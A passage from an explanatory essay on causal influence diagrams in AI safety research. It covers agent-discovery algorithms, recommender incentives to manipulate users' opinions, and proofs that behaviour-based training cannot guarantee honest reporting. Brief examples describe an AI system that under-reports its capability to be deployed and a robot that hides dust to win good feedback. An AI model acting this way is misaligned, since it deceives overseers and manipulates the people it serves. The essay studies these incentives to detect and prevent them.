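To represent the difference, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for every node, which represents how that node depends on its causes. For influenced opinions, this is how users react to posts. For predicted clicks it is the predictor's formula, and for the decision it is the recommender's policy. A graph that includes these variables and the arrows between them is a *mechanised causal graph*. If the predictor comes from session logs, a change in how users react would change the formula, which would change the policy. The mechanised graph therefore has a path from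 users' reactions to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence, because the recommender adapts its behaviour to how its posts influence people. In the panda example, training on posts offered singly removes the arrow from users' reactions to the formula, so the path disappears.

They think Everitt and colleagues probably had a safer procedure in mind. The 2021 paper warns that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click, without building in the effect of earlier posts, and suggests training on posts offered individually. But the warning is in the text, so someone who looked only at the diagram couldn't tell which procedure it described.

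Tom Everitt also co-authored the 2022 paper, so its criticism of the method comes from inside the research programme. Kenton and colleagues write that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They extend the doubt to six papers that had applied the method to problems such as reward tampering and unfair predictions. They reason that if different readings of one graph lead to different conclusions, it seems impossible to infer incentives from the graph.

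Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the graphical method only when no mechanism, other than an agent's decision rule, depends on another mechanism. They consider this a reasonable assumption in many settings, and causal modellers commonly make it. But it fails whenever the reward comes from a model fitted to the behaviour of the people the system will influence, as it does for this recommender and for chatbots whose training reward comes from a model of human ratings.

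Another of their examples shows that even a single arrow can be ambiguous. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a human can override. Their diagram represented the agent's whole policy as one node, with an information link from the override to that node. A reader who took the node for a single action would conclude that the agent sees, before it acts, whether a human has overridden it. In Kenton and colleagues' version, each action depends only on the observed state, and what the agent has learned about overriding affects its decision rule instead.

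Analysts can still disagree after adding mechanism variables. When Kenton and his co-authors announced *Discovering Agents* in a blog post of the same name, Roman Leventov objected to their new recommender graph in a comment. He argued that the model of the user's opinions is already a mechanism, so the original diagram had mixed mechanism and object-level variables. In his version, the user model and the click formula are learned together and depend on each other. If the formula is instead a fixed rule, the arrows into it disappear, and a change in users' reactions need not change it.

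### What "everything else equal" leaves out

Armstrong and Gorman found a further problem that arises even if the developers sincerely try to predict what the unmanipulated user would do. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them equipment. A newcomer who loses to an expert with a spectacular mace may overrate the mace and buy it, although a cheaper sword is just as good. The redesign rewards the system for what the player would have spent with their original ranking of the weapons and everything else unchanged. The diagram has no path through the new ranking, so the criterion again rules out an instrumental control incentive on that ranking.

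But the match also teaches the newcomer how to fight with a mace. That knowledge affects what the player buys, but the diagram includes it only implicitly, in the arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases. In the system's data, the players who overrate the mace are exactly the ones who have learned to use it, so a predictor can fit the data perfectly by attributing mace purchases to either the ranking or the knowledge. Restoring the original ranking removes the mace's advantage if the system has learned to attribute purchases to the ranking. But if it has learned to attribute them to knowledge, it goes on matching newcomers against mace experts even after the ranking is restored.

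The learning system here faces the same ambiguity as the two analysts who disagreed about agitation and headlines. Its data include no player who knows how to use the mace but hasn't come to overrate it, so it can't infer from them what such a player would buy. If the expert had used a flashy sword instead, every newcomer would have learned the same thing about fighting, whichever opponent they met, and the redesign would have worked.

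One of the researchers behind the redesign replied that the absence of a control incentive had never meant safety from side effects. Armstrong and Gorman thought the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking deliberately. The researcher agreed that the issue might have subtleties.

The commenter with the panda example also explained why companies might not choose the safer way of training. Learning from only one post per user would keep original and influenced opinions apart, but it would discard most of the useful data. Pooling clicks from many users provides plenty of data, but makes it very hard to tell which opinions users held before they saw the posts. Kenton and colleagues describe fitting to past user data as common practice, so the reassuring reading of the diagram may be the less likely one.

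### Who is the agent?

The remaining example is the actor-critic system, a widely used design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each available action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The critic's training objective is to minimise the squared difference between its estimate for the chosen action and the actual reward. The actor's objective is to choose an action with a high estimate.

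In 2019, Paul Christiano privately questioned whether incentive analysis could handle an actor-critic system, and Kenton and colleagues credit him with the objection. An analyst might reasonably treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. The critic's estimates are then the decision, and their accuracy is the utility. The state and the reward affect accuracy, but neither is on a directed path from the estimates to accuracy, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on either. But people build actor-critic systems to change the state in ways that bring reward. Christiano's third doubt in 2021 concerned a system with the same structure.

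The criterion gives this answer only if the diagram has no arrow from the critic's estimates to the actor's action. With that arrow, the path estimates → action → state → reward → accuracy would run through both variables. There is a case for leaving the arrow out, even though the actor acts on the estimates. Standard training methods adjust the critic's estimate for an action that the actor has already taken, and don't reward the critic for steering the actor towards actions that are easier to predict.

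Adding the arrow would reverse the answer, but possibly for the wrong reason. Suppose the actor can go left, which always brings a reward of 0.5, or right, which brings 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the critic were optimised only for accuracy and could influence the actor's choice, it would give "right" a very low estimate. The actor would then go left, and the critic's estimate of 0.5 would be exactly correct. A normally trained system should instead learn that "right" is worth 1 on average and go right. The diagram with the arrow would correctly show an incentive to influence the reward, but it would misrepresent the system as seeking predictable rewards instead of high ones.

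Kenton and colleagues argue that the correct diagram at this level of detail has two agents. The critic chooses the estimates and aims for accuracy. The actor chooses the action, and its utility is the critic's estimate for that action. If the payoffs of left and right were swapped but the critic's estimates stayed the same, the actor's best choice would stay the same too. After retraining, the critic's estimates would change, and the actor's choice would change with them. So the pair adapts to how actions affect the world, though the actor responds only through the critic's estimates.

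The single-agent criterion doesn't apply to this diagram. Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need a new concept to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic on the state and the reward.

They also give a coarser diagram, which keeps only some of the variables and has a single agent. In this diagram, a directed path runs from the decision through the state to the reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward. They regard this diagram as accurate too, though less detailed. Leventov favoured another diagram for a textbook version of the algorithm, in which the action is the only decision and the critic's estimates are absorbed into the mechanism that produces the action.

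Kenton and colleagues reject the critic-only verdict because, they say, the system is trying to influence the state and reward "in an intuitive and practical sense". They recognised the bad diagram because they already knew the answer. With an unfamiliar system, an analyst might have no such intuition to check the diagram against, which is partly why the paper also offers an algorithm for deriving diagrams from experiments.

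### Wrong diagrams and different levels of detail

When two diagrams disagree about whether gender affects grades, or whether rain wets the ground, at most one is right about any particular system. Such cases give the critic of the diagrams limited support, because they confirm that the verdict depends on the modelling but not that the modelling is a matter of taste. Kenton and colleagues also consider the critic-only diagram of the actor-critic system a mistake, because it leaves out the actor's decision and objective. The appendix pairs help the critic of the diagrams somewhat more than the gender arrow does, since an analyst could watch the system under every possible policy and still not know which diagram to draw.

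The recommender example is the critic's best evidence. Every arrow in its diagram is correct under either way of training the predictor, but one way produces a recommender that shows pandas because they change people's minds, and the other produces one that doesn't. The criterion gives the same reassuring result for both. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know how the developers trained the predictor, and by then has probably worked out the answer without the criterion.

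Analysts can also choose how much detail to include, and several diagrams of the same system can be accurate at once. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which then gives correct or incorrect readings. If the diagram includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision, correct readings are the utility, and the thermometer is a means to an end. If the analyst omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the analyst omits the readings instead, it becomes the utility. These diagrams don't conflict, because in all of them someone is deliberately making a particular kind of thermometer.

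Sometimes, however, two accurate diagrams of the same system give opposite answers. Suppose a shopping site's posts advertise products but also tire its users, and that users' purchases depend on their income but not on their tiredness. If an analyst combines tiredness and income into one node called "user", there is a path from posts through the user to purchases, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the user. If the analyst separates them, neither is on a path from posts to purchases, because posts don't affect income and tiredness doesn't affect purchases. The incentive is therefore impossible. The coarser diagram is accurate but contains too little information to rule the incentive out.

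Combining parts of the environment in this way can create paths but can't remove them, so it can only cause false alarms. Dividing up the agent is riskier. An analyst who splits an actor-critic system into its parts and tests each alone may find that neither has an incentive to influence the world, although the whole system is built to do so.

In the discussion under *Discovering Agents*, a co-author said he expected that choosing coarser variables would usually not affect whether a system contains any agent at all. He did not expect this to hold for the number of agents or for which variables count as decisions and utilities, and he had no formal results yet.

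## Can experiments replace the analyst's judgement in drawing the graph?

Experiments can replace part of the analyst's judgement. Kenton and colleagues describe a procedure that finds a diagram's arrows, decisions and utilities by intervening on the system, so the analyst doesn't have to assume in advance which part of the system is the agent. But the analyst still has to choose the variables. The procedure also requires changing how each variable works and then letting the system adapt, which is hard to do with a large AI system.

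### Agents as systems that adapt

On this account, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

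Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if an observer can describe its behaviour more briefly by assuming it has an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this test considers only what the system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent. The test also fails for very simple systems, because the description of a single yes-or-no choice cannot be shortened.

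Whether a system adapts can depend on where the analyst draws its boundary. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy is frozen, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the agent is the training process.

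The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as chosen with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The diagram is choice → position → cheese, where "cheese" is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not.

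Each of these nodes also has a mechanism variable. For position it is the 0.75, for cheese it is the 0.9, and for the choice it is the mouse's decision rule. Changing either number changes the best rule:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that cheese is on the right | Gets cheese by choosing right | Gets cheese by choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
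| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The mechanised causal graph therefore has arrows from the mechanisms of position and cheese to the mechanism of the choice.

An experimenter will find these arrows only if the mouse knows about the changes. Moving the cheese in a single trial would not reveal the arrows, since the mouse would have no chance to adapt, so an intervention on a mechanism has to apply to every trial. The experimenter then waits until the mouse has finished learning and watches enough further trials to work out its new rule.

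### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 draws the mechanised graph. It first treats ordinary variables and mechanism variables alike, then examines the arrows between mechanisms further.

1. Pick two nodes, *W* and *V*, and hold every other node fixed by intervention.
2. Vary *W*. If *V* changes under any setting of the other nodes, draw an arrow from *W* to *V*.
3. Repeat for every pair of nodes, in both directions.
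4. For each arrow from the mechanism of one variable *W* to the mechanism of another variable *V*, test whether the response survives when nothing downstream of *W* depends on *W* any more. If it does, *W* matters for its own sake.
5. Test whether the response disappears when nothing downstream of *V* depends on *V* any more. If it does, *V* was adapting because of its effects.

An arrow that passes both of the last two tests is *terminal*. In the mouse example, the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule is terminal. Nothing lies downstream of the cheese to cut off, so the mouse still responds to where the cheese is, but it would have no reason to change its rule if its choice no longer affected its position. The arrow from the position mechanism is not terminal, because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got cheese.

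Algorithm 2 turns this graph into an ordinary influence diagram. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, a utility if its mechanism sends one, and a chance node otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm correctly labels the choice as the decision, the cheese as the utility and the position as a chance node.

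Even this small example needs many experiments. Its three variables and three mechanisms form thirty ordered pairs, and each pair may have to be tested under every combination of settings for the other four nodes. Kenton and colleagues note that faster search methods exist, though these usually require further assumptions.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns the correct diagram, provided the real system satisfies five assumptions:

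1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Directed paths from decisions to utilities connect everything that belongs to one agent, and never connect two agents.
2. Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
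4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The second assumption is strong for a learning system. If the mouse failed to learn that the cheese had moved, the algorithms would find no arrow, and the experimenter might conclude that the mouse did not care about cheese. The fourth assumption rules out anything that adapts like a decision without being one. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 still finds a decision node, but it may then mislabel other nodes as decisions.

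As the last section explained, even a correct diagram can mislead when a mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. Algorithm 1 can detect such a dependence, because it looks for arrows between all the mechanisms. But Algorithm 2 then leaves most of that information out of the final diagram.

For example, if the developers of the recommender that maximises predicted clicks fitted its click predictor to logs of whole sessions, Algorithm 1 would find an arrow from users' reactions to the click formula. This arrow is not terminal, because predicted clicks have no downstream effects in the diagram and the formula would respond to users' reactions regardless. Algorithm 2 would therefore ignore it and return the same diagram as for a predictor trained in the safer way. An analyst who carried out every experiment perfectly would still get the ambiguous diagram from the last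 section, and would have to go back to the mechanised graph to see the problem. Kenton and colleagues left extending the incentive criteria to mutually dependent mechanisms for future work.

### What the experimenter still has to decide

The algorithms start from a list of variables and a way to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing the variables but no procedure. The choice affects the algorithms' labels, as the thermometer example in the last section showed.

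Suppose an experimenter studying the mouse records its choice and its position but not the cheese. The mouse still changes its rule when the ice changes, and no recorded variable is downstream of its position, so Algorithm 2 labels position as the utility. The experimenter would conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right. That is a fair description as long as the cheese is usually on the right, but it gives the wrong prediction once someone moves the cheese.

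The first assumption also excludes some systems that matter for AI safety. In an assistance game, a human knows their own preferences, and a robot tries to serve them by watching what the human does. Because the two have the same utility, Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so the diagram doesn't distinguish the human from the robot. Kenton and colleagues believe the mechanised graph is still correct in this case, and hope to fix the step that groups decisions into agents.

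In another of the paper's examples, one agent can affect its own utility only because a second agent adapts to the first agent's decision rule. The algorithms classify the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes, so they fail to detect that agent. The paper leaves open which real systems would learn to use this kind of influence.

Some of the experiments may be impossible. To test the recommender, a company would have to change how people react to posts and then retrain the system. It could do this with simulated users, but the answer would depend on the causal assumptions in the simulation. Kenton and colleagues think automatic discovery is most promising where experiments require few resources, as they do in software. With a large model, each change to a mechanism could require another training run. Describing the change in a prompt would take less compute, but would test only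 how the finished model responds to the description.

Kenton and colleagues worked through all their examples by hand and did not run the algorithms on a trained system. As of April 2025, the Causal Incentives research group's list of papers also included no mention of the algorithms being used on a large trained model.

### Learning the graph from a capable system

Another approach is to let the system do some of the causal discovery. If it performs well when its environment changes, it must in some sense have learned how that environment works, and an observer may be able to recover that knowledge from the system's choices. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind.

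In an invented example, a system has to guess whether the ground is wet, without seeing it, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. An observer tells the system about every change to its surroundings. The observer first makes it rain, which wets the ground 80% of the time, and then announces some chance that a cover will keep the ground dry whatever the weather. An optimal system switches its guess from "wet" to "dry" when that chance rises past 37.5%, because the chance of wet ground is then 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The observer sees only the guesses, but can calculate the 80% from the switching point.

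Next, the observer stops the rain, and the ground is wet only 10% of the time. The system now guesses "dry", so the observer announces that a hose may soak the ground instead. The system switches to "wet" when the chance of the hose reaches about 44%, from which the observer can work out the 10%. Because the two figures differ, the observer knows that rain affects the ground. If the arrow ran from wet ground to rain, forcing it to rain would leave the ground as it was, and the figures would be the same. Announced interventions on the rain and the ground can settle the direction of this arrow, which records of the system's behaviour could not do in the garden watering example of the last section.

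Richens and Everitt proved that this works for almost all single-decision diagrams of the type they consider, with exceptions only when the numbers are finely tuned. If the system's policies are optimal under every combination of such changes, they determine every arrow and probability upstream of the utility, including those for variables the system can't observe. If the policies fall slightly short of optimal, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on simulated data from 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables.

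The observer still has to know the variables and the utility function. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as prediction. These tasks can't involve an instrumental control incentive on the environment, and they don't include the original recommender. Richens and Everitt expect that they can extend the theorem to tasks in which the decision does affect the environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

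Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents that do act on their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. An observer gives the agent goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. Suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. The observer can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition between states from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

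$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent either-or goals. For example, the observer could ask it to attempt an action many times and commit in advance to getting a result either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the more likely alternative, so the value of *k* at which its choice switches shows roughly how often to expect the result. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent, the bound on the error in this estimate is 0.1 at 51 sub-goals and 0.01 at 5,001.

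Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the bound would imply. The researchers also proved that nothing can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, since such an agent can be optimal without knowing the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to less general agents.

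A model of this kind would give an analyst limited help. It describes how the whole state changes from one moment to the next, and Richens and colleagues point out that this almost never determines the direction of an arrow between two variables at the same moment. Their theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not what the agent uses it for. And the observer chooses the goals, so the method can't reveal what an agent with its own goals is trying to achieve.

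### What ordinary behaviour leaves open

These methods require observations of how a system behaves under many conditions or goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from a system's behaviour in one environment. They assume that the system acts optimally according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that environment.

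Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Patients' health also depends on their blood pressure and on factors that nobody observes. The developers now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better of its two levels. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree perfectly about the original patients and disagree about the new ones:

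| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

The system would give the new patients B if it had learned the first model and A if it had learned the second. However much data they had on the original patients, the developers could not tell which model it had learned. They could infer only that it rates B somewhere between 40 percentage points worse than A and 80 points better.

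In other cases the range is narrow enough to rule out a decision, and data from several environments can narrow it further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that some part of its surroundings has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Behaviour also can't show whether the system itself regards a decision as fair, meaning that the person affected would have fared equally well if they had belonged to another group.

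One way they narrow the range is to assume something about the causal structure, such as which variables have no hidden common cause. This makes the analyst's judgement an input to the method that was supposed to replace it.

The system's own model may also be wrong. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) so that each agent can have its own diagram of the situation, including what it thinks the others believe. In the paper's example, a human who can see an AI system's true capability tests whether the system reports it honestly. The system mistakenly believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can't see its true capability.

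The system's goal is to be deployed, so its best plan under its own diagram is always to report low capability. If its capability is high, the human sees the lie and refuses to deploy it. Neither diagram alone predicts this outcome as an equilibrium, because the human's diagram predicts an honest report and the system's diagram predicts that the lie will succeed.

The framework can represent such misunderstandings, but someone still has to supply each agent's diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues say in a footnote that even their "ground truth" diagram can be read as the outside modeller's beliefs.

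### Asking an AI system for the arrows

Asking a system how it thinks the world works would be simpler, but training may not produce reliable answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses CIDs to show why. Imagine a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same measurements, so they can check an answer about temperature but not one about sunshine. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give answers that the developers would judge to be true. Both strategies can earn the same rewards in training but lead to different answers later.

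Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the training feedback is correct. Such training might still succeed in practice, but an analyst who received a causal graph from the system couldn't treat the training as proof that the graph reflected the system's beliefs.

A general-purpose language model could instead draw the graph of some other system. Researchers have already asked such models which of two variables causes the other, or fed their answers into statistical algorithms as constraints. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue against both. An arrow from a language model might reflect the data, a common belief in its training text, the wording of the prompt or a mechanism the model made up, and nobody can tell which once the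 graph is finished. They also warn about less visible steps, such as dropping a variable or choosing a direction for an ambiguous arrow to make the graph easier to read.

One proposal is to let language models check data, explain methods and help interpret results, while conventional algorithms compute the graph. An online platform works this way, and its worked example uses a personality questionnaire with 50 statements and nearly 20,000 respondents. If an algorithm finds a hidden variable behind several answers about being organised, for example, the language model may suggest that the variable resembles conscientiousness but should leave the interpretation to an expert.

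Their argument is about what counts as evidence and is strongest for arrows that nobody can check independently. Some arrows in a CID are easier to verify, such as an information link that a language model copies from a system's technical documentation. For the rest, Zheng and colleagues' proposal leaves the decisions to people. The user decides which variables to include, and the user or a domain expert must approve any arrow that comes from background knowledge.

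## Does a diagram expose assumptions or hide them?

One of the method's developers wrote in an online discussion that the main value of CIDs is to make informal arguments precise by putting their assumptions and inferences into a simple formal language, and that CIDs were never meant to find graphs automatically. CIDs do clarify assumptions about how the variables in a diagram relate, but they are bad at showing assumptions about what is inside a node. At least one published safety argument depended on an assumption of this second kind.

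### What a missing arrow claims

In an ordinary sketch of an AI system, an arrow from "human feedback" to "AI" could mean that data moves from one to the other, that a person supervises the system, or that one step follows another. So two engineers can accept the same sketch and still disagree about the system. Tom Everitt once looked into information-flow diagrams of this sort and was surprised by how hard they were to make precise.

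The arrows in a CID have a fixed meaning, so leaving one out makes a claim that evidence could refute. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) gives two rules for an accurate diagram. A directed path should run from one variable to another if and only if intervening on the first could affect the second. If two variables are statistically dependent given some others, the graph must not d-separate them given those others.

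The five-node recommender has ten pairs of nodes. Once we know which node in each pair comes first, the analyst has to decide ten times whether to draw an arrow. The diagram has six arrows, and the four missing ones make these claims:

- The recommender can't observe the user's original opinions directly.
- The original opinions affect clicks only through the other variables in the diagram.
- The recommender's model of those opinions affects the user's later opinions only through the posts it shows.
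- The model affects clicks only through the posts.

A colleague can dispute any item on this list. The second claim, for example, is false if people click out of habit on subjects they no longer care about. Nobody could write such a list from a sketch without rules, because leaving out an arrow wouldn't commit the analyst to anything. Bareinboim (2025), in a technical report on causal inference, likewise treats causal diagrams as a common language for stating what a model assumes.

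However, an arrow's meaning is only as clear as the intervention behind it. As Everitt and colleagues noted in the fitness-tracker paper, Heckerman and Shachter objected in 1995 that it is sometimes unclear what an intervention would be, and asked what it means to change someone's sex. In the grade predictor, changing the gender entry on the application form can't affect which high school the applicant attended, but having been born a different sex could, at least where some schools are single-sex. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the university and still disagree about the arrow from gender to high school, and the diagram wouldn't show why. Heckerman and Shachter proposed adding explicit decision nodes for the possible interventions, which would require the analysts to specify which one they meant.

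### Can an analyst avoid causal assumptions?

Defenders also argue that the assumptions would remain without the diagram. Everitt et al. (2021) claimed that inferring incentives requires knowing the causal relationships in the environment, so less information than a CID contains is often not enough. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) proved a supporting result about strategic classification, the study of decision rules that people respond to by changing their behaviour.

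Miller and colleagues' running example is a software company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. Applicants who know this will contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the rule makes them better engineers, which the paper calls improvement. If contributions are only a sign of skill, applicants raise their scores without getting any better, which is gaming. The company's records of contributions and skill could look the same in both cases.

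Now suppose the company had a procedure that could solve every problem of this type. It takes in the statistics and how hard each feature is for applicants to change, and returns a hiring rule that raises average skill, or reports failure if none exists. We could use this procedure to find the direction of the arrow between contributions and skill. We would give it made-up difficulties, under which applicants can change their contributions effortlessly but can't change anything else. If contributions build skill, some rule will work, so the procedure has to return one. If the arrow runs the other way, changing contributions can't affect skill, so the procedure has to report failure.

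Miller and colleagues prove that someone who already knows which variables are directly connected can find the direction of every arrow with one query of this kind per connection. Statistical records alone can't generally reveal those directions, so any procedure that answers these queries must contain causal knowledge. The proof assumes that whenever one variable affects another, some change to the first would raise the average of the second. This assumption would fail if contributing helped half of all engineers and harmed the rest equally, and nobody could tell in advance who was who. Contributions would then affect skill, but no hiring rule could use them to raise average skill.

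The theorem concerns a procedure that works whatever the costs are, so a company could still find one good rule by luck. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not "hardness results per se" and that the causal knowledge in a successful procedure may be implicit. They also point out that they study the incentives of the people a classifier judges, whereas the fitness-tracker paper studies those of the decision-maker. The argument still applies well enough, because anyone who claims that a recommender has no incentive to influence opinions is making a causal claim, whether or not they draw a diagram.

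Miller and colleagues show that causal assumptions are unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that an analyst needs a diagram to state them, or that a diagram is the best way to do so. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that an analyst can answer causal questions by writing down one joint probability model of everything involved. Such a model still contains causal assumptions, but they are written as equations.

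One of their own examples suggests that a graph is not enough to show whether a hiring rule improves applicants' skill. Suppose a company hires engineers on a test score alone. Studying raises skill, which raises the score, but applicants can also raise the score without gaining skill, say by memorising old questions. Whether the rule makes them better engineers depends on how the two kinds of effort interact. In one version of the model, each makes the other easier, and the best response is to study half a unit more, which raises skill by half a unit. If we reverse the sign of the interaction term, so that each makes the other harder, skill falls by half a unit and test scores rise by exactly as much as before. The causal arrows between study, skill and score are the same in both versions.

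### Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The 2019 comparison paper is the most direct test of whether diagrams expose assumptions. Everitt and colleagues drew thirteen diagrams of ways to train or set up AI systems, including most of the well-known safety proposals of the time. They wanted to know, for example, how two methods of learning a person's preferences differ.

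In reward modelling, the person gives feedback on what the system has done. Developers fit a model to the feedback, and the model supplies the system's reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the assistance game mentioned in the last section, in which the person and the system share a reward that depends on preferences only the person knows. In prose these can sound like two versions of one idea, and the diagrams do have much in common. In both, preferences affect what the person does, and the system learns from it. But the arrows differ:

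| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| How preferences affect the reward | Through the person's feedback | Directly |
| What the person's behaviour affects | Later rewards | The next state of the environment |
| Is the person an agent in the diagram? | No | Yes |
| Does the system see its reward? | Yes | No |

Everitt and colleagues single out the first row as a key difference. Suppose a household robot sweeps dust under a rug, and the owner sees a clean floor and gives good feedback. Under reward modelling, that feedback raises the robot's later rewards for doing the same. The graph has a path from the robot's action through feedback to reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback. Under CIRL, the reward depends on what the owner really wants, so the dust lowers it whether or not the owner looks under the rug. The robot could still gain by influencing what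 the owner does, but only if this leaves the house in a state the owner really prefers.

The diagrams of question-answering systems are informative in the same way. In debate, two systems argue for different answers and a user decides which was more convincing. Both rewards depend on the user's judgement, and no other path in the diagram connects the truth to the rewards. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the text that the winning answer might be wrong, but a reader could see that from the diagram.

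They also explain that they left the reward model out of the reward-modelling diagram to keep the drawing simple. The formal meaning of the arrows in a CID allows this, since the feedback can have an arrow straight to the reward, but it requires a node for the person's preferences, because these explain why one piece of feedback resembles the next. An analyst can therefore leave out the reward model even though its accuracy matters a great deal. A robot that gets its reward from a faulty model may find a state that the model rates highly and the owner would hate.

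The diagram for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) has a similar omission. In this proposal, a weaker AI system answers simple sub-questions, a user combines those answers to answer a hard question, and developers train a stronger system on the result, which then helps to train the next. The diagram could show the weaker systems as agents with their own goals, but Everitt and colleagues found that this complicated the drawing without adding much insight, and treated how the earlier systems work as an implementation detail. How they work matters, however, to anyone who worries that a weaker system might give misleading answers on purpose.

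### Steiner's objections

When the researchers posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, Charlie Steiner, who writes independently about how AI systems could learn human values, said he didn't find such diagrams very useful. He argued that each box stands for a complicated function, and that these functions usually contain far more information about an AI system than the connections between the boxes do.

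A rough count supports this. Once the order of the nodes is fixed, specifying the recommender's graph takes ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits. If one node contains a click predictor with a million 16-bit parameters, specifying that predictor takes 16 million bits. But the number of bits is a poor guide to which ones matter for a given question. The graph's ten bits can be enough to rule out an incentive whatever the parameters are, but when the graph admits one, the answer depends on the parameters. Steiner's point therefore applies mainly to diagrams that admit an incentive, and to verdicts like the one on predicted clicks, where the formal incentive is absent but the outcome depends on how developers trained the predictor.

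He also objected that people divide systems into boxes in different ways, so two diagrams may not be comparable, and gave the diagrams for CIRL and IDA as an example. Everitt agreed that how much to pack into each node is a modelling choice, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes. But he thought the mismatch between CIRL and IDA came from the proposals themselves. CIRL roughly proposes that the system somehow infers preferences from actions, while IDA specifies in reasonable detail what the system learns from. He replied that drawing the diagrams helps people notice this difference.

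That is a fair answer for this pair, but it implies that the common notation doesn't make every pair of proposals comparable. The comparison between reward modelling and CIRL worked because both diagrams are variations on the same basic graph of states, actions and rewards. It would be hard to match CIRL's nodes to IDA's at all.

Steiner had drafted a diagram scheme for methods of learning values, but gave it up because it made sense for a few standard cases and was more trouble than it was worth for the rest. He suggested that if readers have to consult the text to understand a diagram, perhaps the author should just use the text. Everitt said he didn't claim that people should use only CIDs, but that their formal meaning was an advantage over information-flow drawings. Steiner called these good points, but suggested that the paper was using CIDs to communicate, almost as metaphors, rather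 than as a working part of an AI design.

Another reader's later notes on the paper contain a bit of evidence for each side. The reader felt they finally understood reward modelling after seeing the diagram of it, but didn't accept that safety problems could be derived from such diagrams, because the modeller has so much freedom in drawing them.

### The counterfactual oracle

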